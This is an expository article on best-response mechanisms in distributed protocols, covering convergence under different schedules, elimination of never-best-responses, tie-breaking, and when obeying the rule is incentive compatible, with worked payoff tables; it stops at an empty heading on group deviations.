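# Best-response mechanisms for distributed protocols: when repeated best-responding converges, when it is worth obeying, and when it fails

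## Repeated best-responding as a protocol

A best-response mechanism is a protocol whose only rule is that each participant, on its turn, switches to whatever is best for it given what the others are doing. The participants may be people, firms or machines. No central computer collects their preferences or works out a result for them. If the process converges, they reach a state in which none of them wants to switch.

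The subject lies between game theory, the mathematics of choices that affect one another, and distributed computing, the study of machines that must reach a common result without a central controller. Noam Nisan, Michael Schapira, Gregory Valiant and Aviv Zohar gave it a general form in *Best-Response Mechanisms* (2011). They showed that repeated best-responding describes models of two protocols the Internet depends on, the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to choose routes for traffic, and the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which governs how fast computers send data. They also showed that it describes two older problems from economics, how to pair roommates and how to share costs.

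### The game underneath

The protocol runs over a *base game*, which consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff for each player that depends on everyone's choices. For example, two devices might be able to exchange data only when both use the same radio channel, A or B. Each earns 1 if the channels match and 0 if they differ. Game theorists call this a coordination game. In the table below, player 1 chooses the row, player 2 chooses the column, and each cell gives player 1's payoff first.

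| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A *strategy profile* lists each player's current strategy, so (A, B) means that player 1 is on channel A and player 2 is on channel B. A *best response* is a strategy that gives a player its highest payoff against the others' current strategies. For example, if player 2 is on B, player 1's best response is B. If $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff function and $s_{-i}$ is the other players' strategies, then $s_i$ is a best response when $u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) \geq u_i(s'_i, s_{-i})$ for every strategy $s'_i$ available to player $i$.

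A *pure Nash equilibrium* is a profile in which every player is best-responding. "Pure" means that each player uses one strategy rather than randomising among several. The coordination game has two such equilibria, (A, A) and (B, B). An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. If (B, B) gave each device a payoff of 0.1, it would still be an equilibrium, because neither device could do better by switching alone.

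*Best-response dynamics* is the process in which players repeatedly switch to best responses. It can stop only at a pure Nash equilibrium, so it never stops in a game that has none.

### What the protocol has to specify

A complete protocol needs more than the instruction "keep best-responding." It needs a base game with private payoffs, in which each player knows only its own payoff function. It also needs a starting profile, which can be any profile in the main theorems, and three further ingredients that take more explaining.

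One is the *schedule*, the rule that fixes which players update at each time step. Players may update one at a time in rotation, all at once, or in any changing mixture. Schedules need some restriction, since a player who never gets a turn can never change strategy. Jaggard, Schapira and Wright (2009), in *Distributed Computing with Adaptive Heuristics*, call a schedule fair if every player gets infinitely many turns, and *r*-fair if every player gets at least one turn in any *r* consecutive steps. A rotation through *n* players is *n*-fair, and a schedule on which all players always move together is 1-fair. Ferraioli and Penna (2012), in *Imperfect best-response mechanisms*, extend the idea to random schedules by requiring only that every player gets a turn within *R* steps with high probability. If the schedule picks one player at random each time, *R* grows like *n* log *n*, somewhat more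 than the *n* steps of a rotation, because a few players go a long time without being picked.

Theorists count time in rounds, where a *round* is a stretch of consecutive steps in which every player updates at least once. If three players update in the order 1, 2, 1, 1, 3, those five steps make a round. A single step in which all three update is also a round. A bound in rounds applies to both fast and slow schedules. Under an *r*-fair schedule, *k* rounds take at most *kr* steps.

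The mechanism also includes *tie-breaking rules*. Each player has a fixed private ordering of its own strategies and uses it to choose among equally good ones. The ordering may depend only on what the player privately knows. Without such a rule, play may never settle. Suppose player 1 does not care which channel it uses, while player 2 still wants a match. Every strategy is then always a best response for player 1, so it could switch between A and B forever, and player 2 would keep following it. Ferraioli and Penna point out that a suitable small change to the payoffs has the same effect as a tie-breaking rule. Either way, the set of resting points can shrink. For example, if player 1 ranks A above B, the dynamics no longer rest at (B, B).

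Finally, players are assumed to care only about the final outcome, not their payoffs along the way. *Interdomain Routing and Games* (Levin, Schapira and Zohar, 2008) gives a network the value of its route if that route eventually stays constant, and zero otherwise. Its results also hold if a network whose route oscillates instead gets the value of the best route it holds infinitely often. Counting only the final outcome is reasonable for a system that settles quickly and then runs undisturbed for a long time. It is a poor assumption when settling is slow, because a player might then profit from prolonging a transition that benefits it, and the incentive results do not cover that case.

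### Why designers like the rule

Engelberg, Fabrikant and colleagues (2013), in *Best-Response Dynamics Out of Sync*, call repeated best-responding a "natural, simple, and low-cost behavior to build into distributed systems". It is "low-cost" because a player needs to know only its own payoffs and the others' current actions. The player doesn't have to remember the past, know what the others want or predict what they will do next. This suits a device such as a router, which has limited memory and processing power and has to react quickly.

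The rule also keeps preferences mostly private, because a player announces the strategy it has picked but never has to reveal how it ranks the others. Arnosti's *Resumo do artigo*, a Portuguese summary of the 2011 paper, describes the dynamics as limited, gradual sharing of information on the way to an equilibrium.

Game theorists call a rule *uncoupled* if each player's behaviour does not depend on the other players' payoffs. Jaggard, Lutz and colleagues (2014) point out in *Self-stabilizing uncoupled dynamics* that under such a rule no single player can recognise an equilibrium, even though the players can find one together. At (A, A), player 1 can see that it is satisfied, but whether player 2 is satisfied depends on payoffs that player 1 has never seen.

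The same paper proves that when players all move at once and know only their own payoffs, no deterministic rule based on the current profile alone reaches an equilibrium from every start in every game that has one. This holds even for games with two players and two strategies each. With a short memory, success is possible. Some deterministic rule that uses the last three profiles works for every such game, and two profiles are enough when every player has at least four strategies. Best-responding with a fixed tie-break uses only the current profile, so it must fail in some of these games, and the question is which games it works for.

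The rule also applies to systems outside economics. *Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing* (Jaggard, Schapira and colleagues, 2018) considers any system whose parts each compute their next action from the other parts' current actions. If each part gets a payoff of 1 when its action equals the one it would compute, and 0 otherwise, best-responding reproduces the original system exactly. For example, a logic gate in a circuit without a clock becomes a player with two strategies, 0 and 1. Gates have no incentives, but engineers still need to know whether the circuit settles.

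### Convergence from any start

Computer scientists had their own version of this demand long before the 2011 framework, called *self-stabilization*, which goes back to Edsger Dijkstra's work in 1974. A system self-stabilizes if, from every possible initial state, it reaches a set of legitimate states and stays there. Such a system needs no reset after a power cut or a memory error, because whatever state the last fault leaves behind, however corrupted, counts as a new initial state.

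Best-response dynamics that converge from every starting profile are self-stabilizing, with the equilibria as the legitimate states. Convergence is slightly stronger than self-stabilization, since the players must come to rest at one profile, while a self-stabilizing system may keep moving within its legitimate set. Convergence from every profile is also useful when the base game changes, for example because a cable breaks or a company changes its preferences, and the payoffs change with it. The old equilibrium is then an ordinary starting profile in the new game, and the players have to reach an equilibrium from there.

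According to Jaggard and colleagues, game theorists had studied natural rules of behaviour in depth but mostly assumed that players' moves were coordinated. Researchers in distributed computing accounted for bad timing and corrupted starting states but had no notion of natural behaviour for a self-interested participant.

### One game, two schedules

The coordination game illustrates how timing can matter. The two devices start on different channels, at (A, B), and both follow the rule.

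| Step | Taking turns, player 1 first | Both at once |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (A, B) | (A, B) |
| 1 | (B, B) | (B, A) |
| 2 | (B, B) | (A, B) |
| 3 | (B, B) | (B, A) |

When the players take turns and player 1 goes first, it switches to B to match player 2. Player 2 then gains nothing by switching, so play converges after one step. If player 2 had gone first, both would have settled on A, so the schedule determines which equilibrium they reach.

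When the two devices move together, each switches to the channel the other is leaving, so they remain mismatched. The next step swaps them back, and the cycle never ends, even though each device always plays a best response to what it sees. Fairness does not prevent the cycle, because this schedule already gives every device a turn at every step. That makes it 1-fair, and no schedule can be fairer.

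However, the cycle ends for good as soon as only one device updates in a step. If each device updates independently with probability one half at each step, exactly one of them updates half the time, so a mismatch lasts two steps on average. A little random delay therefore solves the problem for these two devices.

Choosing strategies at random does not work in every game, however. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell studied a rule under which a player keeps its strategy if it is best-responding and otherwise picks any of its strategies at random. Jaggard and colleagues prove that with simultaneous moves this rule succeeds in every two-player game that has an equilibrium, provided one player has only two strategies. Hart and Mas-Colell had already shown that when each player has three strategies, no uncoupled rule, randomised or not, succeeds in all games if it uses only the current profile.

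The worst schedule also matters in practice because nobody controls the schedule. Engelberg and colleagues observe that a computer can do a great deal of calculation in the few milliseconds light takes to cross a continent. Two distant machines can therefore each respond before hearing that the other has moved, which has the same effect as moving at the same time. Endless oscillation can also occur outside radio channels. Jaggard and colleagues prove that any game with unique best responses and at least two equilibria can oscillate forever under some fair schedule.

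### Two questions

The first question about any best-response mechanism is whether the process settles whatever the schedule. For the coordination game the answer is no.

The second question is whether following the rule is in each player's interest. It may not be, because the rule prescribes the best choice against what the others are doing now, and they will react. Suppose player 1 earns 2 when both devices use channel A, and the rest of the table is unchanged. The process starts again at (A, B), and the players take turns, with player 1 first. If player 1 obeys, it moves to B, the process stops, and it ends with 1. If it stays on A, player 2 best-responds by moving to A, and player 1 ends with 2. The process converges in both cases, but player 1 does better by disobeying.

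A protocol is *incentive compatible* when no player can get a higher final payoff by departing from it while the others obey. *Best-Response Mechanisms* describes the problem as finding when "local rationality" amounts to "global rationality". The same four researchers also wrote a three-page overview of the question, *When is it best to best-respond?* (2011). They identify a class of games, defined by repeatedly eliminating strategies that are never a best response, in which repeated best-responding converges. It is also incentive compatible in these games if the payoffs meet a further condition.

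### Where the framework came from

The framework grew out of Internet routing. Levin, Schapira and Zohar's working paper *The Strategic Justification for BGP*, dated November 2006, started from the fact that self-interested companies own the Internet's networks and might be willing to manipulate the protocol. *Interdomain Routing and Games*, the fuller treatment of January 2008, already has the two-level structure described above. The lower level is a "One-Round Game", in which each network picks a neighbour to forward its traffic to. The upper level is a "Convergence Game" of unlimited length, in which a scheduler decides who acts and when messages arrive. The scheduler may delay messages between neighbours but cannot block them forever or shut a player out.

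In December of that year, Nisan, Schapira and Zohar (2008) moved from routing to games in general in *Asynchronous best-reply dynamics* ("best reply" is another name for best response). They allowed for simultaneous updates and for messages that arrive late or not at all, and gave both sufficient and necessary conditions for convergence. They addressed only the first question in that paper.

Gregory Valiant joined them for the January 2011 paper, which covered both convergence and incentives in one theorem and applied it to routing, congestion control, matching and cost sharing. That June the four published a companion paper, *Best-response auctions* (Nisan, Schapira and colleagues, 2011), on auctions in which bidders keep revising their bids, including the format that most online advertising auctions used at the time.

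## Convergence by ruling out strategies that are never best

In the coordination game, each channel is a best response to something, so neither device can rule one out, and the two can keep swapping channels forever. *Best-Response Mechanisms* instead considers a class of games in which some player has a strategy that is never its best response, whatever the others do. Once that strategy is ruled out, another player may find that one of its own strategies is now never best, and so on until each player has only one left.

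### Never-best-responses and dominated strategies

A *never-best-response* (NBR) is a strategy that is not a best response to any combination of the other players' strategies. In symbols, $s_i$ is an NBR if, for every $s_{-i}$, player $i$ has some strategy $s'_i$ with $u_i(s'_i, s_{-i}) > u_i(s_i, s_{-i})$. The better strategy $s'_i$ can depend on $s_{-i}$.

Game theory has an older and stricter notion, the dominated strategy. One strategy strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff against every combination of the other players' strategies. A mixture, which is a random choice among strategies with fixed probabilities, can also dominate a strategy if its average payoff is always higher. A dominated strategy is always an NBR, because if a mixture does better on average against some $s_{-i}$, at least one strategy in the mixture does better too. But an NBR need not be dominated,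 as this table of player 1's payoffs shows.

| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 3 | 0 |
| **Player 1: B** | 0 | 3 |
| **Player 1: C** | 2 | 2 |

C is never the best response, since A has a higher payoff against left and B has a higher payoff against right. But nothing dominates C. A mixture that plays A with probability $q$ and B otherwise has an expected payoff of $3q$ against left and $3(1-q)$ against right. These add up to 3, and a mixture would need a total above 4 to beat C in both columns.

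C is still useful to a player who has to guess the opponent's move. If player 1 thinks left and right are equally likely, C yields 2, while A and B each yield 1.5 on average. The classic form of the elimination, which Bernheim and Pearce introduced separately in 1984, allows for such guesses. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) explains that it removes only strategies that are never best against any mixed strategies of the opponents, and that the remaining strategies are called rationalizable. A player in a best-response mechanism sees left or right before it reacts, so it never picks C. Elimination can therefore remove more strategies than in the classic form, but only for players who react to the current profile. A player that responded to the average of past play might well choose C.

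### Elimination sequences

An *elimination sequence* is a chain of shrinking games, $G = G_0 \supset G_1 \supset \dots \supset G_r$. At each step, one player discards one or more strategies that are NBRs in the current game. A game is *NBR-solvable* if some elimination sequence ends in a single profile.

Apt and Simon (2012) give a small game of this kind in *A Classification of Weakly Acyclic Games*. Its payoffs, with the strategies relabelled, are as follows.

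| | Player 2: x | Player 2: y | Player 2: z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: a** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Player 1: b** | 1, 2 | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1: c** | 2, 2 | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

The elimination takes four steps:

1. Player 1's best response is a against x, b against y and a against z. It never has a reason to play c, so c goes.
2. Strategy y was a best response only to c, so player 2 can now discard y.
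3. Against both x and z, player 1 does better with a than with b (3 to 1 and 2 to 1), so b goes.
4. Against a, player 2 earns 2 from x and 0 from z, so z goes and only (a, x) is left.

Eliminating dominated strategies would remove no strategies here, because c is the only NBR initially and no mixture dominates it. A mixture of a and b must put more than half its weight on a to beat c against x, but less than half on a to beat c against y.

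The profile that remains is the only pure Nash equilibrium of the original game. Apt and Simon prove this by observing that elimination neither removes nor creates equilibria, because a best response to surviving strategies always survives. Any combination of the others' strategies that is still present in $G_k$ was also present at every earlier stage. Player $i$'s best response to it was therefore never an NBR, so no step could have removed that response. For the same reason, an NBR remains an NBR as the game shrinks, so the order of elimination cannot affect the final game.

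This argument assumes that a best response always exists, which is true whenever the strategy sets are finite. *A Primer on Strategic Games* describes an infinite game in which this assumption fails. Each of two players picks a number. The only best response to a number above 50 is 50, and there is no best response to a number that is 50 or less. Eliminating every strategy that is never a best response leaves each player with only 50. But 50 is not a best response to 50, so both players picking 50 is not an equilibrium.

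### Why the players follow the elimination

The convergence half of the 2011 theorem, as Ferraioli and Penna restate it, is that best-response dynamics in an NBR-solvable game reach the equilibrium from every starting profile and under every schedule, within as many rounds as the shortest elimination sequence has steps. (The incentive half needs clear outcomes as well, but convergence does not.)

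The proof shows that from the end of round $k$ onward, every player's current strategy belongs to $G_k$. This holds for $k = 0$ because every profile belongs to $G_0$. Suppose it holds for some $k$, and let $i$ be the player who discards a strategy $d$ in the step from $G_k$ to $G_{k+1}$.

Player $i$ gets at least one turn during the next round. The other players are then all using strategies in $G_k$, and $d$ is not a best response to any combination of those, so player $i$ does not choose $d$. The others keep choosing best responses to strategies in $G_k$, which are always in $G_k$ themselves, so player $i$ also avoids $d$ on every later turn. By the end of the round, every player's strategy is in $G_{k+1}$ and stays there. After $r$ rounds the players are in $G_r$, which has only one profile.

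The argument works regardless of which other players move at the same time, because player $i$'s reason for avoiding $d$ holds against every combination in $G_k$, including the one the others are moving to.

Apt and Simon prove a narrower version, in which players move one at a time and the next to move is always the one who has gone longest without best-responding. They also show that the schedule needs some restriction, since a solvable game may cycle forever if the schedule gives some players permanent priority. In matching pennies, one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ, so exactly one of them always wants to switch. Suppose, for example, that players 1 and 2 play matching pennies while player 3 chooses 1, and both simply prefer 0 when player 3 chooses 0. Player 3 always prefers 0. The game is solvable, because player 3 discards 1 and then the other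 two do the same. But if player 3 starts at 1 and gets a turn only when neither of the others wants to move, its turn never comes, and the schedule never completes a round.

The players must also choose best responses, and improvements that fall short of the best are not enough. In the three-by-three game above, let play start at (c, x), with the players taking turns:

| Move | New profile | Mover's payoff |
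|---|---|---|
| Player 2 switches to y | (c, y) | rises from 2 to 3 |
| Player 1 switches to b | (b, y) | rises from 2 to 3 |
| Player 2 switches to x | (b, x) | rises from 1 to 2 |
| Player 1 switches to c | (c, x) | rises from 1 to 2 |

Play is back where it began, and the cycle can repeat forever even though every move raised the mover's payoff. Only the last move breaks the best-response rule, because player 1 chose a payoff of 2 when playing *a* would have earned 3. That move brought back a strategy that player 1 should have abandoned for good.

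### How many rounds it takes

Every elimination step removes at least one strategy, and at the end each of the $n$ players has one left. No sequence can therefore have more than

$$\sum_i |S_i| - n$$

steps, where $|S_i|$ is the number of strategies that player $i$ starts with. Arnosti gives this number of rounds as the bound in the main theorem. If no player has more than $m$ strategies, it is at most $n(m-1)$.

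The length of the shortest elimination sequence, which Ferraioli and Penna write as $\ell_G$, often gives a much better estimate of the convergence time, because a player can discard many strategies in one step. Suppose two players have 100 strategies each, and each player has one strategy with a higher payoff than the other 99 whatever the opponent does. The first bound is 198 rounds, while the shortest sequence has two steps. Both players actually reach their best strategy in the first round, because everyone gets a turn in each round, whereas an elimination sequence handles one player per step.

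Convergence time can also depend heavily on how players break ties. Apt and Simon give the beauty contest as an example of a solvable game. Each player picks a whole number from 1 to 100, and those closest to two thirds of the average share a prize of 1. Suppose three players all start at 100 and always move at the same time. Against two opponents on 100, every number from 1 to 99 wins the whole prize, so all 99 are best responses. If players break ties by choosing the lowest number, all three jump to 1 and reach the equilibrium in one round. If they choose the highest, they move to 99, then to 98, and so on, and take 99 rounds to reach it. The general bound for this game is 297.

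### A chain of four players

Ferraioli and Penna study a game in which the players have a fixed order and each plays 0 or 1. Playing 0 always gives a payoff of 0. Playing 1 gives a payoff of 1 if all earlier players are playing 1, and a large negative payoff otherwise. Player 1 has nobody before it, so playing 1 is always its best choice.

The elimination runs down the chain. Player 1 discards 0. With player 1 certain to play 1, player 2 has no use for 0 either, then player 3, then player 4. With four players the sequence has four steps, and the count of strategies gives the same bound, since 8 − 4 = 4. This is what happens when everyone starts on 0 and all four update together:

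| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In round 1, players 2, 3 and 4 each respond to a profile in which player 1 is still on 0, so they stay on 0. In round 2, player 2 sees player 1 on 1 and follows, while players 3 and 4 still see a 0 ahead of them. Each round fixes one more player, so the bound of four rounds is exact for this schedule.

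Other schedules reach the same profile, but the time they take varies. If the players move one at a time in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, each sees the switches of everyone before it, so one round is enough. In the reverse order, each round again fixes only one player, and the chain reaches equilibrium on the thirteenth turn.

A starting profile that looks close to the equilibrium may save no time. Suppose players 2, 3 and 4 are already on 1 and only player 1 is on 0. When all four update together, player 1 switches to 1, but the other three see a 0 ahead of them and switch to 0. After one round the profile is 1, 0, 0, 0, as in the table, with three rounds still to go. Elimination keeps a player's choice in place only when every earlier step is already settled, so the three correct choices further down the chain saved no rounds. Ferraioli and Penna use this weakness to show how much damage occasional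 mistakes can do.

### One equilibrium is not enough

Every NBR-solvable game has exactly one pure Nash equilibrium, but a game with exactly one equilibrium need not be solvable, and best-responding may never find it. Apt and Simon give this example:

| | Player 2: L | Player 2: C | Player 2: R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: T** | 0, 2 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1: M** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: B** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

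The only pure equilibrium is (B, R). The four cells in the top left, where player 1 uses T or M and player 2 uses L or C, form a version of matching pennies. From (T, L) player 1 switches to M, then player 2 switches to C, player 1 returns to T, and player 2 returns to L. Neither player has a reason to try B or R, because B is best only against R, and R is never the best reply to T or M. At each of the four profiles only one player wants to switch, so no schedule can break the cycle.

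Elimination makes no progress here because every strategy is a best response to some strategy of the other player. For player 1, M is a best response to L, T to C, and B to R. Removing player 2's indifference among its three strategies when player 1 plays B would not help. If player 2's payoff at (B, R) were 1 instead of 0, the equilibrium would be strict, meaning that either player would do worse by switching alone, but the cycle would be the same.

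The players can leave this cycle only if player 2 picks an improvement that is not its best response. At (T, C) player 2 earns 0, and it could earn 2 from L or 1 from R. If it picks R, player 1's best response is B, which brings them to the equilibrium. In the earlier three-by-three game, picking a lesser improvement kept the players from converging, so lesser improvements are not reliably better or worse for convergence than best responses.

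Iimura (2015) showed that elimination solves a finite two-player game exactly when the game has no cycle of best responses and is what John Nash called strongly solvable. Iimura counts a game as solved when elimination leaves exactly the set of equilibria, which may contain more than one profile. A central part of strong solvability is that equilibria are interchangeable, which means that if each player picks its part of any equilibrium, the result is also an equilibrium. The game above fails because it has a cycle. The coordination game has no cycle when players switch one at a time, but it is not strongly solvable, because (A, A) and (B, B) are equilibria and (A, B) is not.

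Elimination can be useful even when it stops early. Ferraioli and Penna call a game NBR-reducible to the smaller game that remains, and the convergence proof still applies up to that point. Suppose the two radio devices have a third channel so noisy that using it always brings a loss of 1. Each device discards it, and within two rounds both use only A or B from then on. Their play then depends only on the coordination game, so if they move simultaneously, they may still swap channels forever.

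### When tie-breaking decides

So far, a best response has been any strategy whose payoff is at least as high as that of every alternative. The 2011 paper uses a wider definition of an NBR that accounts for each player's tie-breaking rule. Under it, $s_i$ is an NBR if, against every $s_{-i}$, some alternative has either a higher payoff or the same payoff and a higher rank in the player's private ordering. A player who best-responds and breaks ties by this ordering never chooses such a strategy, so the convergence proof works as before.

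The wider definition can shorten an elimination sequence. In the solvable three-by-three game, x and z tie when player 1 plays b. If player 2 ranks x above z, it can discard y and z together once c is gone, and the elimination takes three steps instead of four.

It can also determine whether the players converge at all. Ferraioli and Penna discuss this game:

| | Player 2: 0 | Player 2: 1 |
|---|---|---|
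| **Player 1: 0** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1: 1** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The only pure equilibrium is (1, 0), where player 1 plays 1 and player 2 plays 0. Player 1 is indifferent there, since it earns 0 whether or not it switches. In every other cell of the table, one player strictly gains by switching. From (0, 0), player 2 moves to 1, then player 1 moves to 1, then player 2 moves back to 0, which brings them to (1, 0).

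Ferraioli and Penna compare two ways of breaking the tie when one randomly chosen player updates at each step. If player 1 keeps its current strategy whenever that is still a best response, play settles at (1, 0). If player 1 instead picks at random among its best responses, play eventually moves from (1, 0) to (0, 0) and the cycle starts again.

Under the fixed tie-breaking orderings of the 2011 framework, convergence likewise depends on how player 1 ranks its strategies. If player 1 ranks 1 above 0, strategy 0 is an NBR under the wider definition, because it ties with 1 when player 2 plays 0 and loses to it when player 2 plays 1. Player 1 discards 0, player 2 discards 1, and by the theorem play converges to (1, 0) within two rounds under any schedule. If player 1 instead ranks 0 above 1, it switches to 0 at (1, 0), so no profile is stable and the players cycle through all four forever.

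The two cases have the same payoffs and best responses and differ only in player 1's private ordering. Player 1 can find the ordering that works without knowing anything about player 2's payoffs, because strategy 1 never gives it a lower payoff than strategy 0 and sometimes gives it a higher one.

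## When following the rule is a player's best strategy

In some NBR-solvable games, play converges under every schedule and a player can still gain by breaking the rule. Here is one:

| | Player 2: L | Player 2: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: T** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Player 1: B** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Player 1 earns 1 more from T than from B in either column, so it discards B. Player 2 then discards R, and best-responding ends at (T, L), where player 1 earns 2. If player 1 instead always plays B, player 2's best response is R, so play stops at (B, R) and player 1 earns 3. Player 1 loses 1 by playing B instead of T, but gains 2 because player 2 switches from L to R.

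Economists know this advantage from Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 model of two competing firms, in which a leader commits to an output and a follower best-responds to it. Suppose production is free and the price is 12 minus the total output. If both firms keep best-responding, their outputs approach 4 units each and each firm earns 16. If one firm instead commits to 6 units, the other's best response is 3 units. The price is then 3, so the leader earns 18 and the follower earns 9.

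A real firm has to convince its rival that the commitment will last. A player in a best-response mechanism doesn't, because an obedient rival reacts to the current strategy without predicting the next one. *Beyond myopic best response (in Cournot competition)* (2012), which also concerns firms that choose outputs, starts from a similar objection, that Nash equilibrium ignores the possibility of one deviation leading to "an avalanche of successive changes" by others.

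Player 1 knows only its own payoffs, so it cannot be sure that playing B will lead player 2 to choose R. If player 2 preferred L against both rows, staying at B would earn player 1 only 1. But player 1 can try B, wait for player 2's turn, and return to T if player 2 doesn't move to R. Only the final payoff counts, so player 1 loses nothing by trying. Keeping payoffs private therefore does little to prevent this kind of manipulation.

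### Clear outcomes

The 2011 theorem rules out such games with a condition on payoffs. In Ferraioli and Penna's statement of it, an NBR-solvable game has a *clear outcome* if every player $i$ has an elimination sequence with the following property. If $i$ first discards strategies in the step from $G_k$ to $G_{k+1}$, then the equilibrium $s^*$ is $i$'s best profile in $G_k$:

$$u_i(s^*) \geq u_i(s) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ in } G_k.$$

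The elimination sequence may differ from player to player. Player $i$ may prefer some profiles of the full game to the equilibrium, as long as other players' eliminations remove those profiles before $i$ eliminates any of its own strategies.

The opening game violates the condition for player 1. Player 2 cannot eliminate either strategy at the start, because L is best against T and R is best against B. Every elimination sequence therefore begins with player 1, and $G_k$ is the whole game. Player 1's best profile is (T, R), which gives player 1 a payoff of 4, compared with 2 at the equilibrium. The condition holds for player 2, who chooses between payoffs of 1 and 0 once B is eliminated. So only player 1 can gain by disobeying.

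Ferraioli and Penna give a game with the same pattern of best responses and a clear outcome. Here it is with 10 in place of their arbitrary large number:

| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: top** | 12, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Player 1: bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 10 |

Player 1 again moves first in every elimination sequence, but now the equilibrium (top, left) is its best profile in the whole game. Player 2 would much rather be at (bottom, right). It has no way to get there, because top is better for player 1 in both columns. If player 2 holds out on the right, it ends with 0 instead of 1. (Ferraioli and Penna use the game to show that occasional mistakes can make holding out worthwhile after all.)

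Some games need a separate sequence for each player:

| | Player 2: a | Player 2: b |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: a** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1: b** | 1, 4 | 0, 0 |

Both players discard b, and the equilibrium (a, a) gives each a payoff of 2. No single elimination sequence satisfies the condition for both players, because whoever discards first does so in the full game, where that player's best profile gives it a payoff of 4. But each player can have its own sequence, in which the other player discards first. Each can rely on the other's elimination because the other will abandon b whatever happens.

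### Why a lone deviator cannot gain

The incentive half of the theorem is that best-responding is incentive compatible in a game with a clear outcome. To prove it, suppose that every player except $i$ best-responds, while $i$ may behave in any way, including staying put, choosing at random, remembering the whole history of play or knowing everyone's payoffs. Take the elimination sequence that the clear-outcome condition provides for $i$, and let $G_k$ be the game in that sequence just before $i$ first discards any strategies.

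The earlier steps eliminate only other players' strategies, so $i$ still has all its strategies in $G_0, G_1, \dots, G_k$. When a player $j$ discards a strategy $d$ in one of those steps, $d$ is not a best response to any combination of the other players' strategies in the current game. Those combinations include every strategy of $i$, so $j$ avoids $d$ regardless of what $i$ does.

Play then enters $G_k$ within $k$ rounds and stays there, by the same round-by-round argument as in the convergence proof. The only difference is that $i$'s own moves need no justification, because all of $i$'s strategies are in $G_k$.

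The clear-outcome condition implies that no profile in $G_k$ gives player $i$ more utility than $u_i(s^*)$. If $i$ obeys, all players are best-responding, so play converges to $s^*$ and $i$ gets $u_i(s^*)$, which means $i$ cannot do better by disobeying.

The limit applies at every step after the first $k$ rounds, so it also covers a deviator who never lets play settle. Ferraioli and Penna credit such a player with the limit superior of its payoffs, which in a finite game without randomness is the highest payoff that keeps recurring. This favors deviators. In the opening game, player 1 could hold B until player 2 moves to R, switch to T to collect 4, go back to B until player 2 returns to L, and repeat, and it would be credited with 4. Levin and colleagues allow for a subtler deviation in routing, where a network might set off endless oscillation elsewhere while its own route stays constant.

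With two players, the clear-outcome condition is necessary as well as sufficient under this accounting. Suppose player 2's best response to some player 1 strategy $s$ is $b$. Player 1 can play $s$ until player 2 answers with $b$, switch to the strategy it likes best against $b$, and then start over. It can therefore keep returning to any profile that remains once player 2 has discarded its never-best-responses. If any of those profiles gives player 1 a higher payoff than the equilibrium, player 1 gains by disobeying. With more players, a deviator may have less control over what the others do together, so this argument no longer applies.

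### Payoffs along the way

The proof compares only final payoffs. The three-by-three game from the previous section shows what can happen if earlier payoffs count too. It has a clear outcome, (a, x), which pays player 1 its maximum of 3. Suppose player 2 starts on y and ranks z above x when they tie, and the players take turns with player 1 first. Player 1 can obey, or it can go straight to *a* and stay there:

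| Step | If player 1 obeys | Its payoff | If player 1 holds *a* | Its payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (b, y) | 3 | (a, y) | 1 |
| 2 | (b, z) | 1 | (a, x) | 3 |
| 3 | (a, z) | 2 | (a, x) | 3 |
| 4 | (a, x) | 3 | (a, x) | 3 |

Over four steps, player 1 earns 9 by obeying and 10 by disobeying. When it disobeys, it accepts a low payoff at first but avoids the detour through z.

From the fourth step on, both columns are identical, so the total gain from disobeying is 1 however long the protocol runs. Similarly, in any game with a clear outcome, after a finite number of rounds an obedient player earns $u_i(s^*)$ at every step and a deviator earns no more. Disobeying therefore can't raise a player's long-run average payoff, though it might benefit a player that cares mostly about the next few steps.

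The protocol must also run long enough. In Arnosti's summary, the theorem requires at least as many rounds as the general bound on convergence time. Ferraioli and Penna mention another rule, which stops the protocol when nobody has changed strategy for a certain number of steps. This is safe if those steps cover a full round. Every obedient player has then had a turn and kept its strategy, so none is using a strategy it should have discarded, and the profile is in $G_k$. With fewer steps, the protocol could stop at a profile that an obedient player was about to leave.

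### Other players who disobey

Obeying is best when the others obey, but not against every rule they might follow. Suppose player 1 in Ferraioli and Penna's game plays top until player 2 has played right for ten turns in a row, then plays bottom forever. Player 2 settles on left and earns 1 if it obeys, but earns 10 if it keeps playing right. This rule is a bad choice for player 1, which then ends with 0, but a faulty machine might follow it.

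Levin and colleagues, in their 2006 working paper, take up an argument by Jeffrey Shneidman and David Parkes that designers should not expect following a distributed protocol to be a participant's best strategy unless the others follow it too. A participant that follows the protocol while everyone else runs a completely different one will probably suffer for it. Likewise, Nisan and colleagues show for auctions that best-responding is a bidder's best course "given that all other bidders are repeatedly best-responding".

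Part of the guarantee holds even if some players disobey. Ferraioli and Penna observe that play enters $G_k$ as long as the players who make the first $k$ eliminations follow the rule. If the other players disobey, they cannot raise the most that player $i$ can earn, but they can lower what $i$ earns by obeying. In their game, no player eliminates anything before player 1 does, so player 1 can earn at most 12, whatever player 2 does. But if player 2 keeps playing right, player 1 earns only 1.

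### Deviating as a group

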